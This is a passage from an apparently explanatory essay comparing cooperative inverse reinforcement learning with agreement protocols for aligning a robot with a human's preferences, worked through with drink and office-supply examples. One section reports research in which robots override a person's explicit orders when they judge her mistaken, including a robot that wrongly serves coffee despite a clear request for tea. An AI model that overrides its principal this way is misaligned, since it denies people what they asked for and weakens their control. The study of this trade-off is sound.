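The parties may also fail to agree. If the probability of failure is at most δ for each of three objectives, the probability that at least one fails is at most 3δ. The loss can then be as large as 1, so the average loss is at most 2ε + 3δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.13.

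Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, use a similar bound with the roles reversed. In their model, a human chooses an action after talking with several AI systems whose goals differ from hers. In one version, she reports her expected value for every action in each round. Their bound on her loss includes twice her estimation error, because she may undervalue the best action and overvalue the one she picks. They also allow for a human who only tends to pick the better actions, which adds a term to the bound that shrinks as she picks the best action more reliably.

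How strict the 2ε limit is depends on the scale of the objectives. Suppose the robot could also scald the human, at a reward of −99. Rewards now run from −99 to 1, and rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 shrinks the difference between the right and the wrong drink from 1 to 0.01. With ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.1, or 10 on the original scale, so a limit that was strict when only drinks were at stake now allows the robot to mix up tea and coffee every time.

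A game with many decisions has a similar problem, because its objectives are rescaled totals. With γ = 0.9, a single decision can lose as much reward as one step can give and still be within a limit of 0.1.

### Agreeing on which action is best

The optimality objective, which is 1 when an action is optimal and 0 otherwise, avoids some of these difficulties. In the drinks example, it is 1 for tea and 0 for the other drinks if θ = T, and 1 for coffee and 0 for the others if θ = C. Suppose there is one best action and the robot's expectations are within some ε < 1/2 of the true values for every action. Then the robot expects a value above 1/2 for the best action and below 1/2 for every other, so it chooses the best action and loses no reward.

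The optimality objective also suits the office-supplies robot that had learned only whether θ was above or below 1/2. That robot could pick the right batch, but it and the human did not yet agree on what the batch was worth. Under this objective, they already agree exactly. If θ is above 1/2, both assign 1 to the paperclip batch and 0 to the other two.

The drawback is that the optimality objective ignores how much better one action is than another. Suppose tea is worth 0.51 and coffee 0.49 if θ = T, and the values are swapped if θ = C. A robot that values both at 0.5 is within 0.01 of each drink's true value and can lose at most 0.02 by choosing the wrong one. Under the optimality objective, however, its expectation for each drink is 1/2 away from the human's, so the criterion requires more messages even though the choice hardly affects the reward.

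The objective also leads a robot to choose badly when it has to act before the conversation ends, as happened in the office-supplies game. In the original drinks example, such a robot would not choose water, even though water has the highest expected value.

Collina and colleagues have separate results for these two kinds of knowledge. One applies when a perfectly aligned AI system could teach the user exactly which action is best. The other requires only that she could learn approximately what each action is worth, but it assumes she reports her beliefs honestly and follows a particular rule for choosing.

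### When the robot also knows something

In a CIRL game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, because both see the world state. Suppose instead that only the robot knows whether its flask holds tea or coffee, and only the human knows which drink she wants. Each now has private information that the other needs.

Let x be 1 if she wants tea and 0 if she wants coffee, and let y be 1 if the flask holds coffee and 0 if it holds tea. Serving the flask is worth 1 if x and y differ and 0 otherwise. All four combinations are equally likely.

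The human knows x and the robot knows y, but whatever the values, each gives the flask an even chance of being right. Both therefore expect 1/2, as Alice and Bob did when the parcel's arrival depended on whether their two facts matched. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such exchanges end in a common estimate, and here the parties start with one. But that estimate is off by 1/2 in every state, and announcing estimates will not improve it.

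Adding an objective for each action doesn't help this time. If the robot can also serve water, worth 0.6, the parties agree exactly on water as well. The robot serves the water, and the human loses 0.4 whenever the flask held the right drink, which is half the time. The 2ε limit doesn't apply because it requires the robot's expectations to be accurate, and here the parties agree even though those expectations are inaccurate.

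Either the human could solve the problem by naming the drink she wants, or the robot could by naming what is in the flask. Their expectations of the reward reveal neither fact. A designer could add the contents of the flask as another objective, which the robot's report would settle. This would work only if the designer knew that the contents matter and the parties could use what they learned from one objective in another.

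Hellman and Samet's condition fails here too. The human and the robot each have two groups of states, for a total of four groups. The finest common coarsening has only one group, because the overlap between the two partitions links all four states. The condition requires the total number of groups to equal the number of states plus the number of groups in the coarsening, which is 4 + 1 = 5. The parties' beliefs fix four probability ratios when three would determine the prior, so their beliefs can conflict.

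They do not conflict in the flask example, because both parties start from the same even odds. The failed condition therefore does not explain their ignorance. It matters if their priors differ. Suppose the human thinks the flask holds the right drink nine times out of ten, whichever drink she wants, while the robot still thinks the chance is even. With x written first, state 01 is nine times as likely as 00 under her beliefs, and 10 is nine times as likely as 11. Under the robot's beliefs, 00 is as likely as 10, and 01 is as likely as 11. No single prior can satisfy all four requirements.

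She reports 0.9 for the flask whatever she wants, and the robot reports 0.5 whatever the flask holds. Neither report rules anything out, so their reports stay 0.4 apart forever. Nayebi's convergence proof assumes that if two agents disagree, one of them will eventually receive a message that surprises it and refines its partition, but here each knows in advance what the other will report. In the earlier exception to the theorem, neither agent had seen anything. The theorem also fails here, where both have private information. When only the human has private information, a difference in priors cannot block agreement in this way, provided the robot gives the true θ some probability.

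### When agreement implies accuracy

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, give a condition that rules out cases like the flask. They count an estimate as accurate if it is close to what the agents would believe after pooling all their information. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* devotes a chapter to the result.

Their condition is that the agents' pieces of information are substitutes, which means that learning one piece is worth no more to someone who already has the other. They measure the value of a piece of information by how much it reduces the average squared error of an estimate. In the flask example, an observer who knows neither x nor y estimates 1/2 and has an average squared error of 1/4. Learning x alone leaves the error at 1/4, so it is worth nothing, but learning x when y is already known reduces the error to 0.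 The two pieces are therefore complements, since each is useful only with the other.

The condition also has to hold after the agents have partly narrowed down the possibilities. If a conversation shows that Alice's information lies in any set S and Bob's in any set T, their pieces of information must still be substitutes within those sets. Frongillo and colleagues call this property rectangle substitutes because, in a table with Alice's possible information along one side and Bob's along the other, the pairs that remain possible form a rectangle.

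The parcel example, with f = (2x + y)/3, satisfies the condition. Customs clearance and the state of the road each add a fixed amount to f, and they are independent, so learning one is worth the same whether or not you know the other. Alice and Bob reached the correct value there.

Frongillo and colleagues measure disagreement as a quarter of the average squared gap between the agents' estimates. They prove that if this is at most ε and the substitutes condition holds, each agent's average squared error is at most 10ε^(1/3). In the proof, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If the agents nearly agree, their estimates usually fall into the same interval, so Bob would learn little from being told which interval Alice's estimate is in. The substitutes condition implies that anyone who knew both her interval and Bob's information would be close to the truth, so Bob must already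 be close.

The cube root makes this a weak guarantee. An agent who estimates the average of f never has an average squared error above 1/4, so the theorem improves on this only if 10ε^(1/3) is below 1/4, which requires ε to be below 1/64,000. The agents' estimates would typically have to be within about 0.008 of each other.

One-sided private information always satisfies the condition. The human already has the robot's information, so it has no value to the human, and its value to anyone else is at least zero. The theorem therefore covers assistance games, but the direct argument gives a much tighter bound. The robot's error is exactly its distance from the human's estimate, so its average squared error is at most 4ε. At ε = 1/64,000, this bound is 1/16,000, compared with 1/4 from the general theorem.

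Frongillo and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens gradually as the condition fails, with a violation of size d adding at most d to the error. The flask example violates the condition by 1/4, so under exact agreement the error can be at most 0 + 1/4, which equals the average squared error that the human and the robot end up with.

Collina and colleagues use this theorem to show that a conversation can teach the user what her actions are worth. They restate it as a limit on the error itself, although the original limits only an average and so permits larger errors in rare cases. They consider the substitutes condition reasonable in many settings, such as when the human and the AI system both observe noisy versions of the same signal.

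Two doctors reading the same scan may be in that position, but a person and her assistant often aren't. She knows what she wants, and the assistant knows what is in stock or what its actions will do. Information divided this way tends to be complementary. For example, knowing that she wants tea does little to help someone choose a flask if they can't tell which one holds tea.

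## Informative actions and direct reports

In an agreement protocol, the human tells the robot what she expects, and doing so doesn't reduce her reward. A CIRL game has no separate channel for messages. The robot learns about θ only by watching the human's actions, and those actions also earn reward. The action that earns the most reward now may not be the one from which the robot learns the most.

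### The price of a hint

The office-supplies game is small enough that we can measure this conflict. The human makes two items, then the robot makes its batch, and θ is the weight on paperclips. The conflict arises only when θ is close to 1/2. None of the eight values used earlier is close enough, so here θ can again be any number from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely.

Suppose θ = 0.45, so the human slightly prefers staples. She could play in three ways:

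| The human's approach | What she makes | What the robot makes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for immediate reward | two staples, worth 1.1 | 90 staples, worth 49.5 | 50.6 |
| Teaches through her action | one of each, worth 1 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 51 |
| Reports θ free of charge | two staples, worth 1.1 | 50 of each, worth 50 | 51.1 |

A human who acts for immediate reward makes two staples whenever θ is below 1/2. A robot that knows this and sees two staples can conclude only that θ is between 0 and 1/2. Its average estimate is 1/4, so it makes 90 staples, although the mixed batch would be slightly better for this human. If she makes one of each item instead, she gives up 0.1 in the first round and gains 0.5 in the second. She would get the mixed batch and keep the 0.1 if she could report θ without losing any reward.

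To find where teaching starts to pay, compare the two totals for any θ below 1/2. Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth

2(1 − θ) + 90(1 − θ) = 92(1 − θ),

and one of each followed by the mixed batch is worth 1 + 50 = 51. The totals are equal when 1 − θ = 51/92, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. The game is symmetric, so the upper switching point is 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the same two fractions for optimal play. The calculation counts both rounds equally. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lower switching point moves only to 37/83, which is still about 0.446.

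The robot's responses must also be its best ones given this policy. If the human makes two staples whenever θ is below 41/92, the robot's estimate of θ after seeing two staples is about 0.22, and 90 staples is the best batch. If she makes one of each, the estimate is 1/2 and the mixed batch is best. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy.

If the human could report θ without losing any reward, the robot would switch to the mixed batch earlier, at θ = 4/9, where 90(1 − θ) falls to 50. Between 4/9 and 41/92, the human knowingly lets the robot make the wrong batch. At θ = 0.445, for example, the right batch would earn 0.05 more, but giving the hint would reduce the reward by 0.11. Although she shares the robot's reward and reasons perfectly, she leaves it with a false impression because correcting it would lose more reward than it gains.

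Averaged over all values of θ, the total is 69 if the human acts for immediate reward, about 69.27 if she teaches, and about 69.28 if she reports θ. Teaching gives about 98% of the benefit of reporting θ with no effort. The difference is 0.006, on a scale where one paperclip is worth 1 to someone who cares only about paperclips. If the human had to report in every game, and the time and trouble of reporting outweighed this difference, she would do better to teach through her choice of items. The agreement criterion can't account for the effort of reporting, because the objective doesn't depend on messages.

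### Expert demonstrations

Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as an expert would if no robot were watching, as in the first row of the table. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the office-supplies game to prove that such a demonstration can be suboptimal. In some games, when the robot responds as well as possible to a person who acts this way, the person does better by acting differently.

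They also tested the idea in a simulated grid navigation task. A program playing the human steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then had to collect reward alone from a random starting point. In the expert demonstration, the program went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where the maximum was. In the instructive demonstration, it visited both rewarding areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward parameters, robots that had seen instructive demonstrations lost less reward through ignorance of θ than robots that had seen expert ones. The experiment shows that teaching helps when a program does it well, but it had no human participants.

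Departing from expert behaviour can lower the total reward. In the 2016 paper's illustration of how the robot draws inferences, the human makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. These three ranges are closer in size than those under the optimal policy, but the average total reward is about 68.1, less than the 69 from acting for immediate reward. At θ = 0.35, for example, she makes one of each and gets the mixed batch, for a total of 51, when two staples would have led to 59.8.

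### Teaching takes two policies

Making one of each item is a hint only if the robot responds by making the mixed batch. Whether an action teaches the robot anything depends on how the robot interprets it, and the right interpretation depends on when the human would take that action.

The players could also use an inverted code, in which the human makes two paperclips to ask for staples and two staples to ask for paperclips. A human with θ = 0 then makes two paperclips, which are worthless to her, and receives 90 staples. If she made two staples instead, she would gain only 2 from them and receive 90 worthless paperclips. She has good reason to keep to the code, and so does the robot. The average total is about 68.3, only about 1 less than under the ordinary code.

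Mixing the codes is far worse. If the human with θ = 0 uses the ordinary code and the robot uses the inverted one, she makes two staples, the robot makes 90 paperclips, and the total reward is 2 instead of 92. Each policy would have worked well with a matching partner. Teaching and learning therefore depend on the pair of policies, so a solution to a CIRL game has to specify both.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a cooking game in which the human can signal what she wants by doing nothing. She wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both players earn 1 if they prepare the right dish and nothing otherwise. In the best solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. A cook working alone would waste a turn by doing nothing, but here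 the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup. It couldn't infer this if she added bread or meat, which could go into either dish. With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always prepared the right dish, while a pair whose strategy was based on how an expert would act alone failed up to half the time.

Pairs of learning programs can develop such behaviour without anyone specifying it. Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, trained two agents together to collect one of two kinds of object on a grid. Only one agent, the principal, knew which kind, and the two could communicate only by moving. The trained pair earned an average reward of 4.6, compared with 4.0 for a principal working alone. When each of the principal's moves carried a penalty of 0.4, the assistant's share of the joint reward rose from 1.3 out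 of 4.6 to 3.2 out of 3.6. As in the office-supplies game, the penalty for acting affected how the players divided the work.

The robot's policy can also determine how much it can learn from the human's actions. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a setting in which the robot commits to a policy before the human chooses hers. In one example, the robot unlocks doors in a maze and the human walks to a destination that the robot doesn't know. If the robot opens only one route, two people with different destinations may take the same path. If it opens several, the route a person chooses can reveal where she is going.

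Nayebi instead assumes from the start that the human will report her expectations, whereas CIRL derives such informative behaviour from the shared reward. The agreement criterion doesn't explain why she would report rather than get on with her own work, or why the robot should trust the report.

A designer could bring the two models closer by adding messages that don't themselves reduce the reward to the actions in a CIRL game. Reporting θ would then be part of an optimal pair of policies, but so would reporting 1 − θ to a robot that subtracts the number from 1. The reward gives both players a reason to use some code that works but, unlike an agreement protocol, doesn't specify which one.

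### A coordinator who does not know θ

Since each player's best policy depends on the other's, one can't find the best pair by optimising the policies separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get around this by imagining a coordinator who directs both players. The coordinator sees the world state and all past actions, as both players do, but doesn't see θ. Each step of the game then runs as follows:

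1. The coordinator chooses an action for the robot and a rule δ for the human. The rule lists an action for every possible θ.
2. The human looks up her own θ in the rule and takes the action δ(θ).
3. The coordinator sees her action and rules out every θ for which the rule listed a different one.
4. The world moves to its next state, and the coordinator chooses again.

In the first round of the office-supplies game, the best rule is to make two staples if θ is below 41/92, two paperclips if it is above 51/92, and one of each in between. If b(θ) is the coordinator's probability for θ and the human takes action a_H, the new probability is

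b′(θ) = b(θ) / Pr(δ(θ) = a_H) if δ(θ) = a_H, and 0 otherwise.

Here Pr(δ(θ) = a_H) is the total probability of the values of θ that the action leaves possible. Bob narrowed his partition in the same way after hearing Alice's estimate.

The coordinator now faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem for a single agent that can't see the whole state. The hidden states are the pairs (s, θ), as in the repaired translation. Every pair of policies in the game corresponds to a policy for the coordinator that earns the same total. An agent in a POMDP can always decide optimally from its current belief about the hidden state. The coordinator sees s and shares the robot's information about θ, so optimal play requires tracking only the world state and the robot's belief.

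The players don't need a real coordinator, because each can work out its instructions alone from information they both have. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2013), develops this idea, under the name "common-information approach", for any number of decision-makers who share part of what they know.

Nayyar and colleagues' smallest example has two decision-makers. Each makes a private yes-or-no observation, both see a shared one, and each chooses between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of observations, so each decision-maker has 2⁴ = 16 strategies and there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who has seen the shared observation only has to tell each decision-maker how to respond to the private one. That leaves 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of instructions for each value of the shared observation,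 or 32 in all. Nayyar and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent, so the shorter search still finds the best pair of strategies.

In the general model, the coordinator has to track everything each decision-maker might privately remember, which can grow with every step. In CIRL, this private information never grows beyond θ, so planning is much easier.

In the common-information approach, the parties agree in advance on how each will use her private information. This differs from Aumann's kind of agreement because they may never arrive at the same estimate. Suppose θ = 0 and the human makes two staples under the optimal rule. She knows that 90 staples will be worth 90, while the robot expects them to be worth about 70. Both are following their agreement even though their estimates differ by about 20.

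Before Nayebi's agents can agree on estimates, they must agree on a protocol for using their private information. Once they have, the only question left is how long their estimates take to converge.

A central plan may be hard to put into practice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow the coordinator's rule, though they suggest that the plan might help train people to teach better. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, classes the coordinator construction as an exact reduction, meaning that it preserves the value of every strategy, but warns that a reduction can be valid for planning and useless for learning. Computing the plan requires knowing the rewards, the transitions and the prior. Two players who learn separately have no such plan, and in the office-supplies game they could settle into the inverted code,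 since neither would gain by changing strategy alone.

### Planning without listing every rule

The coordinator's problem has few hidden states but many actions, because each rule assigns a human action to every value of θ. With three human actions and eight values of θ, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 rules. The coordinator also chooses one of three robot actions, so it has 19,683 choices at each step.

Malik and colleagues reduce this to the three robot actions. A robot's plan σ consists of an action a_R now and, for every human action a_H, a further plan v(a_H) to follow if she takes it. The human knows the state and θ, so once the plan is given she can calculate what each of her actions would lead to and take the best one. The planner can do the same calculation for her and skip all the other rules. The value of a plan in a hidden state x = (s, θ) is

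V_σ(x) = R(x) + γ · max over a_H of Σ T(x′ | x, a_H, a_R) · V_v(a_H)(x′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′. This is a version of the Bellman update, the standard way of computing values backwards from the end of a problem. The only change is the maximum over the human's actions. Malik and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is still optimal.

The office-supplies game shows why the method works. If the robot responds to two staples with 90 staples, to one of each with the mixed batch, and to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, the human's three actions lead to totals of 92(1 − θ), 51 and 92θ. Choosing the action with the largest total for each θ gives the optimal rule, including its switching points, without comparing it with any other rule.

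In the cooking game with two ingredients, the standard method took about 4.4 seconds for two recipes and 395 seconds for three, and it ran out of memory with four. The new update took about 0.1 seconds for three recipes and 0.3 seconds for six. The new update also works if the human sometimes makes mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends in a known way on the values she calculates.

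### The Markov assumption

Nayebi argues that CIRL gives up some coordination for tractability. In his account, CIRL uses the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and the actions taken in it, to compress past interactions into a belief, whereas the agreement framework keeps the full message history. He expects the history to allow "richer coordination beyond myopic updates", especially with noise, adversarial agents or changing objectives.

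The Markov assumption in CIRL concerns how the world changes and doesn't limit what the players may remember. To play optimally, they need to track only the current state and the robot's belief, but this is a theorem rather than part of the assumption.

To see why, suppose two different histories lead to the same world state and the same belief about θ. Any pair of policies then has the same expected total reward after either history, because the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions, and the possible values of θ have the same probabilities. Whatever the players would do after one history would work equally well after the other, so remembering which one took place can't raise the best expected total they can achieve.

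Planning from a belief does not make the players myopic. The human with θ = 0.45 gives up 0.1 now for 0.5 later because she anticipates how her action will change the robot's belief, whereas the isolated expert in that game is myopic.

A robot needs some memory of the past to do well, and a belief is one way to provide it. Woodward and colleagues also trained an assistant with a feed-forward network, which has no memory of earlier steps. When moving carried no penalty, this assistant collected almost nothing, and the team's reward of 4.1 was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.0 that the principal achieved alone.

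In Nayebi's framework, the agents' partitions summarize the history of messages, as the belief does in CIRL. Each agent reports an expectation that depends on its prior and its current partition, so if two sequences of messages leave everyone with the same partitions and the same agent speaking next, the conversation continues identically. Once the agents have a common prior, a group in the partition determines a belief, namely the prior restricted to the states in that group.

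His objection is stronger when the human doesn't follow an optimal policy. Nayyar and colleagues point out that if one decision-maker's strategy uses the entire shared history, the others may also need that history to predict her. Suppose a human switches to the inverted code whenever the robot's previous batch was staples. A robot that remembers only its belief about θ won't know which code she is using. It also has to remember the last batch, which a designer can arrange by adding the batch to the world state. The theorem guarantees that some optimal pair of policies needs only the belief, but an actual person may not follow the human's policy in that pair.

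CIRL assumes that θ stays fixed, so a robot that has become certain that someone wants tea will remain certain even if her taste changes. If her taste changes with probability 1/10 between one day and the next, the robot should assign tea a probability of 0.9 after one day and 0.82 after two. Letting θ change from step to step, like the rest of the state, fixes this. The robot then needs only its belief about the current θ, as long as the chance of a change doesn't depend on anything earlier.

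Keeping the messages doesn't solve this problem in the agreement framework, because partitions only get finer and a state the robot has ruled out never becomes possible again. If the human reports on Monday that tea is worth 1 and on Tuesday that it is worth 0, no state with a fixed taste fits both reports. A state could instead be a whole sequence of tastes, but ten days with two possible tastes each would give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, whereas the CIRL robot would need only one probability.

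A belief also discards useful evidence when the model behind it is wrong. Suppose the robot assumes that the human slips one time in ten, making the item she likes less. If it started with even odds, two pairs of paperclips leave it with odds of 81 to 1 that she prefers paperclips. Ten pairs of paperclips and eight pairs of staples leave it with the same odds, because each pair of staples cancels one of paperclips. The second history suggests that the assumption is false, since the chance of eight or more slips in eighteen would be less than 1 in 5,000 at that rate. To discover this, the robot would have to keep the whole history, not only the odds, and be prepared to revise the assumed rate of slips. If the designer makes that rate part of the hidden state, the belief covers it and again contains everything the robot needs.

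## What is assumed about the human's rationality

The human in the office-supplies game calculates her switching points to three decimal places, and the human in the agreement protocol reports her expectations exactly. Real people don't reliably do either. The two models require different abilities, so human error affects them differently.

### Choosing well and reporting well

CIRL assumes that the human chooses well given θ and that the robot knows how she chooses. The agreement framework assumes that she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, reports her expectation truthfully and knows how the other party's information is structured.

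A person can be rational in her choices but not in her reports, or the reverse. Someone who always picks the drink she likes best may still underrate it at 0.8 because she never gives top marks. Someone else may report exactly what each drink is worth to her, but order out of habit or press the wrong button.

The difference matters most when words and actions conflict. Suppose someone orders six coffees a day but tells her robot that another coffee would be worth only 0.2 to her. A robot that learns from her orders, and assumes that she chooses well, will treat what she said as a mistake and keep bringing coffee. One that learns from her reports will instead treat the orders as a mistake and bring water, worth 0.6.

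In a single decision where only the human has private information, she has nothing to learn from the robot, so the agreement framework requires only that she report accurately.

The human has to be more rational in longer games, because each objective then includes later rewards. To report an objective accurately, she has to predict what she and the robot will do later, which takes the same foresight as playing the assistance game well.

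### How a CIRL robot models the human

The robot can assume that the human follows her policy from an optimal pair. This makes her actions as informative as the game allows, but if she takes an action that her policy never prescribes, whatever the value of θ, the robot has to rule out every θ.

A more forgiving assumption is the Boltzmann model, also known as noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely but every action is possible:

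π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a; θ)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′; θ)/β).

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and the sum is over all her available actions a′. β measures how noisy her choices are. As β approaches 0 she always takes the best action, and as it grows without limit she chooses at random.

In the drinks example, tea is worth 1, water 0.6 and coffee 0 to someone who wants tea. Suppose she orders one drink a day according to this formula.

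| β | Orders tea | Orders water | Orders coffee | Average reward if the robot always obeys | One order for tea multiplies the odds that she wants tea by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 0.6% | 0.95 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 28% | 9% | 0.80 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 41% | 34% | 25% | 0.61 | 1.6 |

The human makes minor mistakes more often than serious ones, so she orders water by mistake more often than coffee. The robot learns nothing from an order for water, because someone who wants coffee would order water just as often as someone who doesn't.

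The Boltzmann model depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing every reward by 90, as in the office-supplies game, makes the human look far noisier unless the designer also divides β by 90. The agreement framework allows objectives to be rescaled freely, so anyone who combines it with a Boltzmann human has to adjust β whenever they rescale the human's objective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a grid navigation task to test how a robot's learning depends on how noisy, or far from optimal, it assumes the human's demonstrations to be. A program played the human and chose instructive demonstrations. The robot lost the least reward when it assumed a moderate amount of noise. If it assumed the behaviour was random, it learned nothing from the demonstrations. If it assumed the behaviour was optimal, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which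 one was right.

### When the robot has the wrong model

Judging by the table, a robot could do better than the person it obeys. With β = 0.5, a robot that always serves what she orders earns 0.80 on average, while one that has learned her taste can serve tea every day and earn 1.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this trade-off in a model where a human who knows θ gives an order at each step and the robot decides whether to follow it. They prove that the best robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. The "if" direction holds because the robot can rule out every θ for which a perfectly rational human's order would not be the best action. Her order is then best for every remaining θ, so it is also best on average.

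If she does make mistakes, the robot obeys her at first and less often later. With even odds on tea and coffee and β = 0.5, it follows her first order, whichever drink she asks for. If she orders tea three times and then coffee, the odds that she prefers tea are still about 55 to 1, so the robot treats the coffee order as a mistake and serves tea. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by overriding her, but the longer it takes to learn what she prefers. Simulations by Milli and colleagues show the same pattern.

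All of this assumes that the robot has the right value of β. Suppose that four people in five prefer coffee, and someone orders tea. If the robot assumes β = 0.5, it raises its probability that she wants tea from 0.2 to 0.65 and serves tea. If its designer overestimates how careless people are and sets β = 2, the probability rises only to 0.29, and the robot serves coffee despite her clear request.

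A less sophisticated robot avoids this error by ignoring the prior and acting on the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes her orders most probable. In the drinks example, it serves tea if she has ordered tea more often than coffee, whatever β is. Milli and colleagues prove that the same holds for any reward that is a sum of features weighted by θ. Her behaviour then depends only on θ divided by β, so a wrong β multiplies the estimated weights by a constant and leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. A wrong β can still mislead the Bayesian robot because β determines how much weight it gives her orders relative to the prior.

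A robot that uses maximum likelihood to infer the human's preferences can still go wrong if its model omits something she cares about. Suppose she wants coffee in the morning and tea in the evening, but the robot's model leaves out the time of day. After six morning coffees, it treats her first evening order for tea as a mistake and serves coffee, whereas a robot that simply obeyed would have served tea. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still learned to do as well as possible.

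Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their simulation) and checks whether each order, taken alone, would be the best action under some θ. If too many orders fail this check, the robot continues to obey. In the simulation, this improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise. However, the check would not detect the missing time of day, because an order for tea and an order for coffee each make sense alone.

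### Why more observation doesn't settle the matter

A robot might try to learn how the human chooses at the same time as it learns what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate how she chooses from what she wants. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all her biases. The robot sees only the policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so observing her behaviour can't rule out any reward function.

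Someone who always drinks tea may like tea and choose well, dislike tea and reliably choose what she likes least, or drink tea out of habit and not care at all. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her for longer doesn't reveal which is true.

The Boltzmann model has the same gap if β may be negative, which makes worse actions more likely. If the menu has only tea and coffee, a person who wants tea and has β = 0.5 and a person who wants coffee and has β = −0.5 both order tea 88% of the time, so a robot that starts with even odds between these explanations will still have even odds after a thousand orders. Serving either drink risks losing the full reward of 1, and tossing a coin loses 1/2 on average whichever drink the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss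 at least half of the largest loss possible.

Choosing the simplest explanation, the usual remedy when many fit, doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Reversing the sign of both takes very little extra code, so "likes tea and chooses well" and "dislikes tea and chooses badly" are about equally simple. Some absurd explanations are among the simplest, such as a reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does. An accurate account of a real person would be longer, because it would have to specify all her biases and how strong they are.

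That last step is less secure than the rest because Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, supported by qualitative arguments, and the measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. But the result about opposite signs doesn't need the conjecture, and it is enough to show that a robot can't rely on simplicity.

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because observation can't supply them. In CIRL, one such assumption is that the human follows their policy from the optimal pair, and another is a Boltzmann model with a positive β. Their theorem is therefore compatible with CIRL, but it means that a robot can't discover from behaviour alone that it started from the wrong assumption.

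In the agreement framework, the human states her expectations, so the robot does not have to make inferences from her actions. But speaking is also behaviour, and a robot that takes "tea is worth 1" at face value assumes that people say what they believe and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply relying on what a person says about her values and biases, since even a minor change, such as the order of the questions, can change her answers.

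### Bayesians with limited computing power

Nayebi first proves that agreement is possible for agents with unlimited computing power, who update exactly and send exact messages. He then considers bounded agents, who can evaluate f at any state and draw samples from one another's priors but can't calculate their updated beliefs directly.

Before the conversation, each of these agents samples a tree of possible states with one level for each message to come. It draws the states at each level from the prior of the agent who will speak then. During the conversation, it estimates its expectation of f by averaging f over the branches, giving more weight to those that fit the messages so far. With enough branches, the estimate is close to what a true Bayesian would report, but the computation can grow exponentially with the number of states.

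Before sending an estimate, the agent rounds it and adds a small random error. The error follows a triangular distribution that peaks at zero and falls steadily to zero probability at −α and α, where α is between ε/50 and ε/40 and ε is the tolerance. If ε = 0.05, the added error is at most 0.00125 in either direction.

This triangular noise keeps small errors in the agents' approximations from having large effects. A listener weights each sampled state by how likely the message would be in that state. With triangular noise, that likelihood falls gradually, so a small error in the listener's calculation has a small effect. If the noise were uniform between −α and α, the likelihood would drop suddenly to zero at the edge, and a small error could make the listener discard a state altogether. Nayebi's convergence proof therefore needs noise whose likelihood falls gradually, such as triangular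 or normal noise.

Nayebi also sets a standard for how closely bounded agents should resemble ideal ones. The economist Robin Hanson used the term "Bayesian wannabe" for an agent that can make sense of what it would estimate if it had enough computing power. Nayebi's "total Bayesian wannabes" must produce conversations that look like those of true Bayesians. If a referee sees the true state and the full transcript and applies any yes-or-no test to them, the probability of a "yes" must differ by at most ρ between the two kinds of agent. If ρ = 0.01, a referee who starts with even odds can correctly guess which kind produced a transcript at most 50.5% of the time.

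Nayebi compares this test to the Turing test, with Bayesian rationality in place of intelligence. The rationality test defines which agents the theorem covers, but it provides no evidence that people are among them. He concedes that people's limited ability to reason about other minds would probably make the procedure intractable unless the probability distributions are easy to sample from.

### A bias that looks like agreement

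Suppose the value of tea to the human is equally likely to be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It is actually 0.6, but she overstates the value of everything by 0.1, so she reports 0.7. The robot trusts her, rules out every state except the one in which tea is worth 0.7, and replies with 0.7.

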